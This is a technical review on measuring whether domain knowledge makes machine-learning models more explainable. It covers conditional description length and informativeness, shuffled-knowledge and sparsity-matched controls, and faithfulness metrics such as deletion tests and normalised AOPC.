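A rule is shorter for people who know its terms. For example, a hospital model might issue a warning when a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, with any of twenty listed painkillers, all of which a pharmacist knows as NSAIDs. If it takes 10 bits to name one of 1,024 drugs and 6 bits to name one of 64 drug classes, the rule takes 210 bits as a list and 16 with the class name, not counting the other words. A patient who has never heard of NSAIDs also needs the list of members, which adds 200 bits for a total of 216. The term therefore shortens the explanation by 194 bits for the pharmacist but lengthens it by 6 for the patient. If ten such rules use the same class, however, the patient needs 360 bits with the term and its definition, compared with 2,100 without them, so the term is worth learning.

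The conditional description length, L(e | k), is the number of bits needed to write down explanation e for a reader who already has knowledge k. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that, in conditional compression generally, whatever comes after the bar does not count towards the length. The ideal form of this measure is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces e when given k. No algorithm can compute that in general, so researchers choose a particular code and count the bits it needs to describe e given k.

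The choice of code accounts for what the reader knows, and it matters because explanations for people have to be short. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defends Kolmogorov complexity as independent of representation because switching from one universal computer to another changes it only by a constant, which is negligible for sufficiently complex functions. In the warfarin example, however, that constant is the 200-bit definition, which is much longer than the 16-bit rule.

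Description length can conveniently include faithfulness. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) add the length of the explanation to the number of bits needed to correct it until it reproduces the model's behaviour. Leaving out an exception shortens the explanation but lengthens the correction. They accept that complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, priors and computing ability, but to automate the evaluation they substitute a measure that depends on the model's own structure and not on the reader.

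*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves that in a complex environment, a model that performs well cannot have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful. The theorem has no term for what the reader knows. Background knowledge could shorten the explanation, but by no more than roughly the length of that knowledge, so the reader must already have learned what the explanation leaves out.

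They describe shortness as necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. A rule that outputs 1 when an odd number of forty inputs are 1 is very short, but people will still make mistakes applying it. Those mistakes would show up in a measure of comprehensibility, which is how accurately people apply a rule after studying it, but not in a count of the rule's bits.

### Knowledge about the model

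*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) addresses what Jung and Nardelli's u mostly leaves out. It represents the user's background knowledge as a set F of models the user considers possible. The user discards every model that would have given a different output from the one observed, then every model for which the explanation would not be valid. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of cases, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of outputs than before.

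The result depends on F, because an explanation can be uninformative when the user knows too little or too much. A gradient, which is how fast the output changes with each feature, is informative if the user knows that the model is a polynomial of limited degree with limited coefficients. It is uninformative if the model could be any polynomial, because the gradient might be quite different a tiny distance away. It is also uninformative if the user already knows the gradient.

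If the model could be anything, the rejected loan applicant who needed $10,000 more income cannot conclude that $11,000 more would also be enough. If the bank has built in the rule that higher income never counts against an applicant, the applicant can draw that conclusion, but only if the bank discloses the rule. Günther and colleagues likewise find that explanations become informative when the model is simple enough and the recipient knows that it is. Their definition determines only whether an explanation is informative, and they leave measuring how informative it is to future research. The definition also assumes that users can work out which models to discard.

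Guo and colleagues infer the user's knowledge from decisions people make without the explanation, instead of describing it directly. Let R(X) be the average payoff an ideal reasoner could achieve with information X. If A is the human decisions and Z is the explanation, R(A, Z) − R(A) measures the new information in Z beyond what A already reflects. They compare this potential gain with the behavioural value, which is how much the explanation changes people's actual average payoff. A researcher using this method needs cases with known correct answers, a payoff for each decision, and participants both with and without the explanation.

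They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, which they did poorly on their own, and heatmaps of influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps of random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap, so much of the benefit may have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information to people's own judgements, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Because the definition measures help with a task, it can give a high score to an explanation that teaches people about hotel reviews and nothing about the model. Defining the task as predicting the model's output would correct this.

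### Why there is no common scale

Each definition leaves the researcher to fix something that affects the score.

| Definition | What represents the user's knowledge | What the researcher fixes | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mutual information (Jung and Nardelli) | A summary of the case | The model, the distribution of cases, perfect inference | Bits about the prediction |
| V-information and REV (Xu and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) | A baseline and a set of predictors | Both of these, and the answer to predict | Bits usable by those predictors |
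| Compatibility cost (Jeyasothy and colleagues) | A list of familiar features | λ, the distance measure, the meaning of compatibility | Squared distance |
| Conditional description length | Terms and facts the reader has | The code | Bits of text |
| Informativeness (Günther and colleagues) | The models the user considers possible | That set, perfect inference | Yes or no |
| Decision value (Guo and colleagues) | Decisions made without the explanation | The task and its payoffs | Payoff, such as accuracy |

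V-information allows a wide range of comparisons in bits, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls its key strength, but these comparisons are reasonable only while the predictors and the target stay the same. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one evaluating language model with another, the score of the same human-written facts rose from 0.115 to 0.381. Bits can also measure uncertainty about different targets. *The Query Channel* (2026) measures uncertainty about which features matter, so finding the right 3 out of 20 takes about 10 bits, whoever the reader is. Those bits can't be compared with one bit gained about a yes-or-no output.

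Dividing the gain from an explanation by the room for improvement would help. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for probes, small models that test what information is in a network's internal representation. A gain of 0.1 over a baseline of 0.5 is all of the possible improvement if the ceiling is 0.6, but a fifth of it if the ceiling is 1. The equivalent for explanations is I(e; ŷ | u) divided by H(ŷ | u), the share of the user's uncertainty about the output that the explanation removes. This share still depends on the user and the output.

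Comparing kinds of knowledge is also difficult because the knowledge can change the model as well as the explanation. Suppose adding a knowledge graph to one model lets its explanations reduce pharmacists' uncertainty about a drug warning from 1 bit to 0.5, and adding an equation to another lets its explanations reduce engineers' uncertainty about a lake's temperature from 3 bits to 2.5. Both reductions are half a bit, but they concern different outputs and different people, and the first is half of the original uncertainty while the second is a sixth. None of the formulas has a separate term for the value of the added knowledge, so a researcher can only calculate the score with and without it, for a stated group and task. To rank the graph against an equation, a researcher would have to add each to a model for the same task and use the same readers and scoring method.

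## Setting up a fair comparison with and without the knowledge

Anyone who claims that prior knowledge made a model more explainable is comparing it, at least implicitly, with a version that lacks the knowledge. A researcher can turn the claim into a number by choosing an audience, a task and an explanation method, and then estimating

gain = Q(with the knowledge) − Q(without the knowledge).

Here Q is the average quality of the explanations, for example the share of a hospital model's drug warnings that pharmacists predict correctly after reading the explanations. Only the knowledge should differ between the two terms. If the informed model comes with written rules and the ordinary one with heatmaps, Q may differ because pharmacists find rules easier to read.

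The second term is the difficult one, because adding knowledge changes other things too. An informed model is often more accurate or has far fewer connections, and its users may pick up the knowledge from the study's instructions. Each of these could raise Q alone. Researchers therefore need several comparison conditions, each keeping one of these side effects but leaving the knowledge out of the model.

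### Whether the model changes

The comparison is simplest when the knowledge goes into the explanation method. The causal constraints of Mahajan and colleagues do not change the bank's model, so every applicant gets the same decision with or without them. A researcher can explain the same decisions by both methods and ask people to predict the same outputs. Any difference in how well people predict must then come from the explanations. It could still have a cause other than the knowledge, such as one method giving shorter explanations, so the two methods should mention a similar number of features.

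If the knowledge goes into training, there are two models to explain, an ordinary one and an informed one. People may find one easier to predict even without an explanation, so the researcher should test them on each model with and without explanations. Suppose they predict the ordinary model correctly 60% of the time without explanations and 70% with them, and the informed model 75% and 80% of the time. The informed model is more predictable, but its explanations add only 5 percentage points, compared with 10 for the ordinary model. The researcher should run the same tests when developers use an explanation to find a fault and then retrain the model, as Rieger and colleagues did with the coloured patches in skin images.

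Automated metrics can also be hard to compare across models. A common test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible scores on such a test differ between models. Rescaling the scores to each model's own limits substantially changed the ranking of models by faithfulness, but preserved the ranking of explanation methods within each model. Raw scores can therefore be used to compare explanation methods on one model, but they can mislead in comparisons between an informed model and an ordinary one.

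### Accuracy and size

People who know a subject can often predict an accurate model's answers by working out the right answers themselves. Suppose pharmacists judge yes-or-no drug warnings correctly 90% of the time and see no explanations of the model. If their mistakes are independent of the model's, they will agree 66% of the time with a model that is 70% accurate (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3) and 78% of the time with one that is 85% accurate. Prior knowledge that only raised the model's accuracy from 70% to 85% would therefore appear to make it 12 points more explainable.

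To prevent this, a researcher can compare versions of similar accuracy, or choose test cases on which both models are right equally often. It also helps to report the model's errors separately, since knowing the subject doesn't help predict them. Matching discards a real benefit of the knowledge, so a hospital deciding whether to adopt the informed model would also want the unmatched result.

Size matters most for visible neural networks, which take their connections from a biological database. *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score* uses such a database to reduce the number of connections from a possible 20,681,472 to 127,985, a more than 160-fold reduction. If such a network is easier to explain than a fully connected one, the reason may be that it has fewer connections.

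The better comparison is with an uninformed network that is equally sparse, meaning it lacks the same share of connections. Selby and colleagues found that 54 of the 86 papers they reviewed included some network without biological knowledge, but comparison with a fully connected network cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of sparsity. They also describe a stricter test, in which DrugCell's developers compared their drug-response network with an ordinary network of the same depth and sparsity. The two predicted about equally well.

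### Training each model several times

A neural network starts training from random weights, which the programmer can reproduce by fixing a number called the seed. Two networks that differ only in their seeds can be equally accurate but have different explanations. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) examined this in P-NET, a visible network that uses genetic data from tumours to predict whether a prostate cancer has spread. P-NET's developers explain it by scoring the importance of each hidden unit.

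Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET with 50 new seeds. Accuracy hardly changed, but many importance scores did, and in two of the six layers the unit that had ranked first in the published network came second. DTox, a model of drug toxicity, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores of two retrained copies ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so some pairs ranked the units in nearly opposite orders. Of the 25 biology-inspired models they reviewed, only one had been trained repeatedly.

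The researcher has to train several networks with the knowledge and several without it, and divide the participants among them. If participants see explanations of only one network of each kind, the study can show that those two networks differ, but not that the knowledge caused the difference, however many people take part.

Repeated training also cannot remove a bias that every copy shares. To look for such a bias, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every input predicted the outcome perfectly, so no gene was more informative than another. Some units still consistently received higher scores, which must have come from their position in the network. The researchers then used the real inputs but shuffled the patients' outcomes, so that there was nothing to learn. The scores were again consistent across seeds and had a correlation of 0.48 with the scores from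 the real data. Units on many paths tend to look important whatever the data contain. A biologist who sees a famous pathway at the top of the list may therefore be seeing an effect of the database's structure.

To correct the scores, they subtracted each unit's score under shuffled outcomes from its real score. AR, the androgen receptor gene, has a well-established role in prostate cancer, and its score stayed high. The score for TP53, a gene involved in so many processes that it often distorts such analyses, fell below zero. The researchers also trained P-NET on four types of cancer. Correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 afterwards. They take this as a sign that the corrected scores are more specific to each cancer. That is plausible, but added noise would also lower the correlations.

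### A regulariser that uses no domain knowledge

Many informed models add their knowledge as a penalty during training, and a penalty can make a model easier to explain even if it contains no knowledge of the subject. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, designed one called ExPO. Around each training example xᵢ, the program samples nearby points, fits a linear model to the network's outputs there, and measures the error of that fit, R. Training then minimises

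Σᵢ [L(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + γR(f, Nᵢ)],

where L is the usual prediction error, Nᵢ is the neighbourhood of the example and γ sets the weight of the penalty. This has the same form as the penalty for breaking a physical equation in informed machine learning, but R only measures how far the network is from locally linear. LIME's explanations are also local linear models, so they should match a network trained this way more closely.

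ExPO, a penalty aimed at explanation quality, cut the average error of LIME's explanations on a dataset of house prices from 0.140 to 0.057, while the network's prediction error stayed about the same (0.14 and 0.15). Across all the datasets, Plumb and colleagues report that fidelity improved by at least 25%, although a few results in their tables are closer to 20%. Standard penalties on the size of the weights had no such effect. A fair control therefore has to be a penalty aimed at explanation quality, like ExPO, because a standard one would be too easy to beat.

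The gain also appeared when people used the explanations. Participants had to raise a model's predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, using the explanations to decide which. In results from 54 people, the average was 8.00 steps with the ExPO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one. The interface hid the feature names, so participants couldn't use what they knew about houses.

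A team whose medical rules improve LIME's fidelity by 25% has therefore not shown that the rules are necessary for that improvement. To show that, it would have to achieve better fidelity than ExPO at similar accuracy. Knowledge can still do things that ExPO cannot. ExPO might make a skin-cancer model's reliance on coloured patches easier to see, but only someone who knows the patches are irrelevant can train the model to ignore them.

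### Shuffled knowledge

A randomised-knowledge control gives the comparison model knowledge of the same form and size, but with its content shuffled. If the comparison model does just as well, the content of the original knowledge was not responsible for the result.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, used this control on models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone, because certain answers are common in the training data. Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to prevent this by training the model to rely on the parts of the picture that people consider relevant. On a test set with a different mix of answers, HINT raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, and SCR raised it to 49.1%. When the researchers marked random parts of the pictures instead, HINT reached 48.1% and SCR 49.1%. Marking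 the irrelevant parts worked about as well. A penalty that used no markings and pushed the score of every answer towards zero reached 48.9%. The researchers conclude that all these methods work by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training.

The human markings did make a small difference to what the models relied on. Shrestha and colleagues counted how often a correct answer depended most on a part of the picture that was not among the three most relevant. This happened less often with human markings than with random or irrelevant ones, but still in 70% of correct answers for HINT and 80% for SCR. A shuffled control can therefore give different results for accuracy and explanations, and a claim about explainability needs the result for explanations.

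A null result can also mean that the real knowledge was poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that evaluations of visual grounding methods hide their benefits. In one training set, selecting relevant objects by their position in the picture gave an average of 5.4 objects per question, while selecting them by meaning gave 2.6. If more than half of the "real" markings are wrong, they may do little better than random ones.

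In *Sparsity is All You Need*, Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) ran the control on 15 published biology models that use pathway databases. They replaced the real links between genes and pathways with random ones, kept the number of links per unit the same, and ran each version 20 times. Real pathways did not predict significantly better in any of the models, and random ones predicted significantly better in three. For five models they repeated the test with 30 different shuffles, which ruled out the possibility that the result came from one lucky shuffle. Where they had to tune a model's settings themselves, they chose settings for the real pathways, so the procedure did not favour the random ones.

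Caranzano and colleagues also compared the explanations from models built with real and random pathways. In a model called DeepKEGG, 21 of the 100 most important features had known links to tumours when the pathways were real, and 20 did when they were random. In two other models, the importance rankings from the real and random versions had correlations of 0.4 and 0.56. They conclude that real pathways gave no clear advantage in interpretability.

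That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. These comparisons concern the inputs, which both versions share, but developers of visible networks mainly promise meaningful hidden units. The label "DNA repair" means little on a unit fed by random genes, and a biologist might well understand the real network better at that level. Caranzano and colleagues did not test this. The correlations are also hard to interpret without knowing how well two copies of the real network agree when only their seeds differ.

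Other results favour the real pathways. In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) trained P-NET from 30 random starts with its real links and 30 with shuffled ones, and it predicted significantly better with the real links. The model in *CeLLTra* identifies cell types from gene activity. Its F1 score was 0.923 when it grouped genes by real pathways and 0.895 when the groups were random.

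The P-NET result is hard to reconcile with that of Caranzano and colleagues, whose list of models includes P-NET. The two teams may have shuffled the links differently. Caranzano and colleagues kept each unit's number of links, while Pedersen and colleagues describe preserving only the overall sparsity and the number of weights. A shuffle that spreads the links evenly removes both the biological knowledge and the highly connected units, which may themselves help prediction. Pedersen and colleagues also used one split of the patients into training and test groups, while Caranzano and colleagues used 20.

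Comparing published models with one another would not isolate the effect of the prior knowledge. *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* ranks DeepKEGG among the top two methods and associates its success with the pathways in its design. But DeepKEGG is one of the three models that Caranzano and colleagues found to predict better with random pathways. Both of the top methods also use transformers, networks that can relate distant parts of their input. P-NET, which also uses pathways, did worse in the same benchmark.

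### Why a shuffled control needs a third model

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *GRAM*, compared models with real, random and no prior knowledge. GRAM predicts future illnesses from medical records. It represents each diagnosis as a weighted mixture of itself and the broader categories above it in a medical classification, so it can use information about a category to represent a rare disease. In the random version, each diagnosis has five categories drawn at random from the same classification. All the models had a similar number of parameters.

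Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, did the same with a program that learns to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The program has a small knowledge graph of facts such as "key opens door", which it uses in one of two ways. Masking forbids actions that the graph implies are pointless, and shaping gives a small bonus for progress.

| Experiment and score | Real knowledge | Random or shuffled | No knowledge |
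|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues: ranking patients by risk of heart failure | 0.845 | 0.823 | 0.831 |
| Syed: speed of learning with masking | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Syed: speed of learning with shaping | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Shrestha and colleagues: accuracy with HINT | 48.2% | 48.1% | 40.1% |

Without the last column, HINT would seem to do nothing, but it adds 8 points for reasons unrelated to the content of the markings. With GRAM and with masking, false knowledge scored below no knowledge, so the gap between real and shuffled knowledge includes the harm done by the shuffled version and exaggerates the benefit of the real one. In Syed's experiment, for example, a mask built on corrupted facts blocked 82% of the opportunities to pick up the key or open the door. Pedersen and colleagues compared only real and shuffled links, so their P-NET result could partly reflect such harm.

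All four rows measure performance. For explanations, Choi and colleagues offer only plots of the diseases, which they judged by eye. GRAM's plot groups diseases from the same branch of the classification together much more than the plots for the random version or the model with no classification do. But the classification used to colour the plot was also built into the model, so the groupings confirm that GRAM retained what its developers put in. Nobody tested whether doctors could predict or understand its outputs better.

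### Telling the users

The remaining control requires no new model. If people understand an informed model better because the study taught them the knowledge, a leaflet explaining that knowledge might have helped them as much. To test this, a researcher can independently vary whether the model has the knowledge and whether the users are taught it.

In this invented example, a hospital builds rules about dangerous drug combinations into its warning model. One group of pharmacy students predicts this model's warnings, and another group predicts the warnings of an ordinary model without the rules. Both groups get the same type of explanation, and half of each group learns the rules beforehand. The table gives the share of warnings the students predict correctly.

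| | Ordinary model | Informed model |
|---|---|---|
| Students not told the rules | .60 | .68 |
| Students told the rules | .70 | .80 |

A careless study would compare only two of these groups. It would introduce the informed model with a lesson on its rules, present the ordinary model without one, and report a gain of .20. The other two groups show where that gain comes from:

- Telling the students adds .10 (.70 − .60).
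- Informing the model adds .08 (.68 − .60).
- The combination adds a further .02 (.80 − .70 − .68 + .60).

Half of the apparent gain therefore doesn't require changing the model. The informed model's benefit is .08 for students who don't know the rules and .10 for those who do (.80 − .70), and the .02 is the difference between the two. If the students who learned the rules resemble qualified pharmacists, .10 is the better estimate for pharmacists and .08 for people with no training. Detecting an effect as small as .02 would take a very large study. The size of the effect also depends on the scale, since the informed model removes a fifth of the errors in the first row (.40 to .32) but a third in the second (.30 to .20).

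The .08 difference still includes any effect of the rules' form. A third model with shuffled rules would help separate that effect from the effect of their content. If students who had not learned the rules predicted this model correctly .65 of the time, only .03 of the .08 would depend on having the right rules, provided that the shuffled rules did not make the model harder to predict.

Students who are not taught the rules should spend the same time on an unrelated lesson, so that the groups differ only in what they learned. A short quiz can check that the other students learned the rules. Knowing the rules can also make students worse at predicting what the model will do. If the ordinary model ignores a dangerous combination, students who know about the danger will wrongly expect the model to warn about it.

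The lesson should cover only the drugs, because a statement about the model, such as "the model always warns about these two drugs," may be true only of the informed model, while "these two drugs are dangerous together" is true in all four groups. Telling people how the model behaves can still be very useful, like the bank's disclosure of its rule about income. To measure its value, the researcher could add a fifth group, who use the informed model and learn both the rules and the fact that the model follows them.

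## Checking that the explanation still reflects the model

A researcher should first check that explanations built with prior knowledge are still faithful to the model. Suppose the hospital's model warns about a patient mainly because of the ward they are on. An ordinary explanation method gives the ward the highest score, which looks absurd to a pharmacist. A method that consults a database of drug interactions gives high scores to warfarin and aspirin instead, which the patient takes. Pharmacists will probably prefer the second explanation, although it hides the model's reliance on the ward. Beckh and colleagues fear that comprehensible knowledge could make people too confident in such explanations, which only approximate the model.

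Readers can't identify an unfaithful explanation just by looking at it. As Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a strange heatmap can come from a faulty explanation method or a faulty model, and the viewer cannot tell which. They treat faithfulness, which they call fidelity, as the foundation of evaluation because without this requirement an explanation could be completely arbitrary. Testing it requires experiments on the model.

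### Faithfulness among the other properties

Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties of a good explanation. Correctness means that everything in the explanation is true of the model, and completeness means that the explanation leaves nothing out. Both concern the explanation's content, as do consistency, continuity, contrastivity and the complexity of the features. Compactness, composition and confidence concern presentation, while context, coherence (their name for plausibility) and controllability concern the user.

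Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that introduced automated metrics, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and reduced the properties to seven: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. They combined correctness and completeness into fidelity because the two are hard to test separately. For example, a heatmap that highlights the entire image is complete but hardly correct. Of the 41 groups, 18 measure fidelity directly, more than for any other property, but there is still no accepted way to measure it.

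| Metric | What the program measures | Property in Nauta and colleagues | Property in Dembinsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | Whether the explanation changes when the model's weights are scrambled | Correctness | Fidelity |
| Deletion, comprehensiveness | How far the output falls without the top features | Correctness, completeness | Fidelity |
| Insertion, sufficiency | How well the top features alone maintain the output | Correctness, completeness | Fidelity |
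| Remove-and-retrain | How accurate a new model is without the top features | Correctness, though not of the original model | Fidelity |
| Surrogate fidelity | How often a simple model gives the same output | Completeness | Fidelity |
| Stability | How much the explanation changes for similar inputs | Continuity | Continuity |
| Size | The number of features, rules or words | Compactness | Parsimony |

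### Whether the explanation depends on the model

A quick first check of a knowledge-informed explanation method is to replace the trained model's weights with random numbers, generate the explanations again, and measure how similar they are to the originals, for instance by the correlation between heatmaps. The randomized model has learned nothing, so an explanation that barely changes cannot describe what the trained model learned. If the method uses a drug database or a template of the brain, that explanation probably came from the database or template.

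Nauta and colleagues recommend scrambling the weights several times, since two explanations can be similar by chance. They also stress that passing this check is necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can change with the weights and still be wrong.

A stricter check uses a model whose workings are already known, so the researcher can tell whether the explanation is correct. It makes sense to choose a model that contradicts the prior knowledge. For example, a researcher could write a simple program that issues drug warnings based only on the ward, then apply both the ordinary explanation method and the database-informed one. A correct explanation would give the ward as the reason for a warning. If the informed method gives the drugs instead, its explanation reflects the database rather than the model. A method that fails on such a simple model is hard to trust on any other, though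 one that passes could still fail on a neural network, which is much more complicated.

### Removing the highest-ranked features

Researchers usually test feature attributions on real networks by removing features and observing the output. A program deletes the highest-scoring feature and records the model's new output, such as the probability it assigns to a warning. It then deletes the next-highest feature, and so on until none are left. The outputs form a deletion curve. If the ranking is correct, the curve falls steeply, so a smaller area under it is better. An insertion curve starts with a blank input and adds the features in the same order. A correct ranking makes this curve rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

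Comprehensiveness expresses the deletion test as an average drop. For a model f and an input x with N features,

comprehensiveness = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without its i highest-ranked features)],

where i runs from 1 to N. A high value is good. Sufficiency uses the same formula but removes the lowest-ranked features first. A low value is good, because the output should hardly change until the important features go.

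*Normalized AOPC* gives an example of a model that adds up four features, each equal to 1, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so its output is 1. Deleting the features in that order lowers the output by 0.4, then by a total of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. The comprehensiveness is the average of these drops, 0.75. In the reverse order, the total drops are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, and their average, 0.50, is the sufficiency.

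### Raw scores from two models

A second model in the same paper has weights of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. It also outputs 1 for this input, but its comprehensiveness is 0.90 and its sufficiency is 0.35. Both explanations list the true weights and are perfectly faithful, so the second model scores better on both measures only because it relies on fewer features.

Prior knowledge can easily raise a model's comprehensiveness score without improving its explanations. For example, if medical rules teach a model to ignore most of a patient's record, the score may rise even if the explanations were already perfect.

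The way a model combines features also matters. If either of two features is enough to maintain the output, deleting one of them changes nothing, but if the model needs both, deleting one is enough to lower the output. In two otherwise identical models built on these principles, the highest possible comprehensiveness was 0.6 and 0.925. *Normalized AOPC* therefore rescales each score to the limits for that model and input:

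normalised score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Both additive models then get a comprehensiveness of 1. Finding the exact limits means trying every order of deletion, and 12 features can be deleted in 479 million orders. For longer inputs, the program therefore keeps only the most promising partial orders as it searches. The researchers found eleven papers at leading venues that compared unnormalised scores across models. Some of these papers proposed training methods meant to make models more interpretable, which is also what developers hope to achieve with prior knowledge.

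An invented example shows how much the scale can matter. For one patient, a program removes the three features that the explanation ranks highest, first from an ordinary warning model and then from one trained with medical rules. It also removes three features at random, many times, and averages the drops.

| | Ordinary model | Informed model |
|---|---|---|
| Output with all features | .95 | .70 |
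| Output without the top three | .55 | .35 |
| Drop | .40 | .35 |
| Drop as a share of the original output | 42% | 50% |
| Average drop for three random features | .30 | .05 |
| Excess over random | .10 | .30 |

The ordinary model's output drops by a larger amount, but the informed model loses a larger share of its output. Comparing against random removals favours the informed model more clearly, because removing any three features would have caused most of the ordinary model's drop. Nauta and colleagues recommend this kind of random baseline.

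The excess over random still depends on how heavily a model relies on a few features, so it does not by itself show which explanation is more faithful. Suppose the three most damaging features would produce a drop of .42 in the ordinary model and .60 in the informed one. The largest possible excess is then .12 for the ordinary model and .55 for the informed one. The ordinary model's explanation achieves 83% of the possible excess (.10 of .12), and the informed model's achieves 55% (.30 of .55). The informed model depends more on a few features, but its explanation is worse at finding them. A claim about faithfulness should rest on these percentages, with the raw drops reported beside them to show how the models differ.

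These corrections are unnecessary when the knowledge goes only into the explanation method, because the starting output, the random drop and the limits are then identical.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A deletion test works only if the output falls because the model has lost information it was using. But the output may fall simply because a photograph with a black rectangle in it is unlike anything in the training data.

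Dembinsky and colleagues note that the scores can also change significantly depending on what replaces the deleted feature, and they list zeros, average values, blurring, random noise and values taken from other cases as options. Some researchers use a generative model to fill the gap realistically. Nauta and colleagues mention that even the shape of a gap can reveal what was there. For example, a model may still recognize a bird from a bird-shaped hole in the picture.

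Prior knowledge could change how a model responds to such inputs. A lake model trained to respect the density equation might give sensible outputs even when half its measurements are blank. Its output would then fall less than an ordinary model's, regardless of how good its explanations are. A researcher comparing the models should try at least two ways of replacing features and check that the result holds for both.

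Duplicated information causes another kind of error. If a patient's record contains a diagnosis and the matching billing code, deleting only the diagnosis may not change the model's prediction, because the model can still use the code. An explanation that correctly names the diagnosis will then get a poor score.

Remove-and-retrain deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on them. The researcher uses the explanations to delete, say, the top 10% of features from every training and test case, trains a new model from scratch, and measures its accuracy. They repeat this with larger shares and compare the results with random deletion. The faster accuracy falls, the better the explanation method was at finding informative features.

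But this tests the explanations on a different model from the one they describe, as Nauta and colleagues point out. The retrained model may learn to use the billing code even if the original never did. Remove-and-retrain is therefore better suited to comparing explanation methods in general than to checking a particular explanation.

When retraining an informed model, the researcher must also decide whether to use the prior knowledge again. The prior knowledge may compensate for the deleted features and make the explanations look worse, but without it the new model is no longer an informed one.

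### Surrogates, stability and size

When the explanation is a surrogate, researchers usually report the share of cases in which it agrees with the original model:

surrogate fidelity = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / (number of cases),

where g is the surrogate. For numerical outputs they use the average error instead. The share can be misleading when one output is rare. If a model warns about 5% of patients, a surrogate that never warns anyone agrees with it 95% of the time. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a variant that calculates fidelity separately for each class, which would expose this surrogate.

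A surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different reasoning, as in Rudin's re-arrest example, so Nauta and colleagues argue that surrogate fidelity does not measure correctness. They cite a proof that for any classifier, someone can build another that gives identical outputs on all the data but has arbitrarily manipulated heatmaps. Stefanowski describes experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which rule-based explanations increasingly missed features in the true rules as the number of features grew. One check is to compare the surrogate's most important features with the original model's, though this relies on another explanation method being faithful.

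Stability is a separate property. A common measure compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input:

instability(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where e(x) is the explanation for x and the maximum is over nearby inputs x′. Nauta and colleagues mention an important condition, which is that the model's output must stay the same for x′. If the output changes sharply, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply too.

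An explanation that is the same for every case is perfectly stable but gives no information about any individual case. Prior knowledge that pulls every brain heatmap towards the same anatomical template creates this risk, even though it will make the heatmaps more stable. The weight-randomisation check can help show whether the heatmaps still depend on the model.

Stability across retrained models is harder to interpret. Some definitions require networks that differ only in their random seeds to have the same explanation, at least when they reason in the same way. Dembinsky and colleagues do not expect different models to share an explanation, because they can make the same predictions for different reasons. On their view, the conflicting importance scores of retrained biology networks could be faithful descriptions of networks that differ. The scores would still be a poor basis for claims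 about biology.

Size is the easiest property to measure. A program can count the features with a non-zero score, the rules in a list, the nodes in a tree or the words in a sentence. When every feature has a non-zero score, entropy measures how concentrated the scores are. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. It is 1.85 bits for one of the two additive models and 1.16 bits for the other, which relies on fewer features. *Normalized AOPC* recommends using entropy to measure differences in concentration, so that they do not affect the faithfulness score.

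A small explanation can leave out most of what the model does, so comparing the sizes of explanations is useful only when they are similarly faithful to the model. Many methods, including LIME, optimise for size or fidelity when they construct an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a metric may stop being a reliable test once a method optimises for it.

### When the metrics disagree

Two reasonable tests of faithfulness can give opposite results. In the record with the duplicated diagnosis, inserting one copy into a blank record may restore the model's output, while deleting one copy from the full record leaves the output unchanged. That copy is sufficient for the output but not necessary. The researcher should therefore decide in advance whether sufficiency or necessity matters. An auditor looking for features that are necessary for the output would choose deletion.

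Researchers have proposed combining several metrics into one score, but Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreement on how to do this. Few metrics have a threshold for what counts as a good explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest using several complementary metrics with different settings and comparing each with a random or very simple baseline.

Inconsistent reporting makes the disagreements harder to resolve. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) examined eleven surveys of evaluation metrics and found five recurring problems. Papers introduce metrics without saying which property they measure, or report scores without the conditions under which they are valid. Few papers test how sensitive a new metric is to its settings, and few discuss conflicts with other metrics. Many don't provide code.

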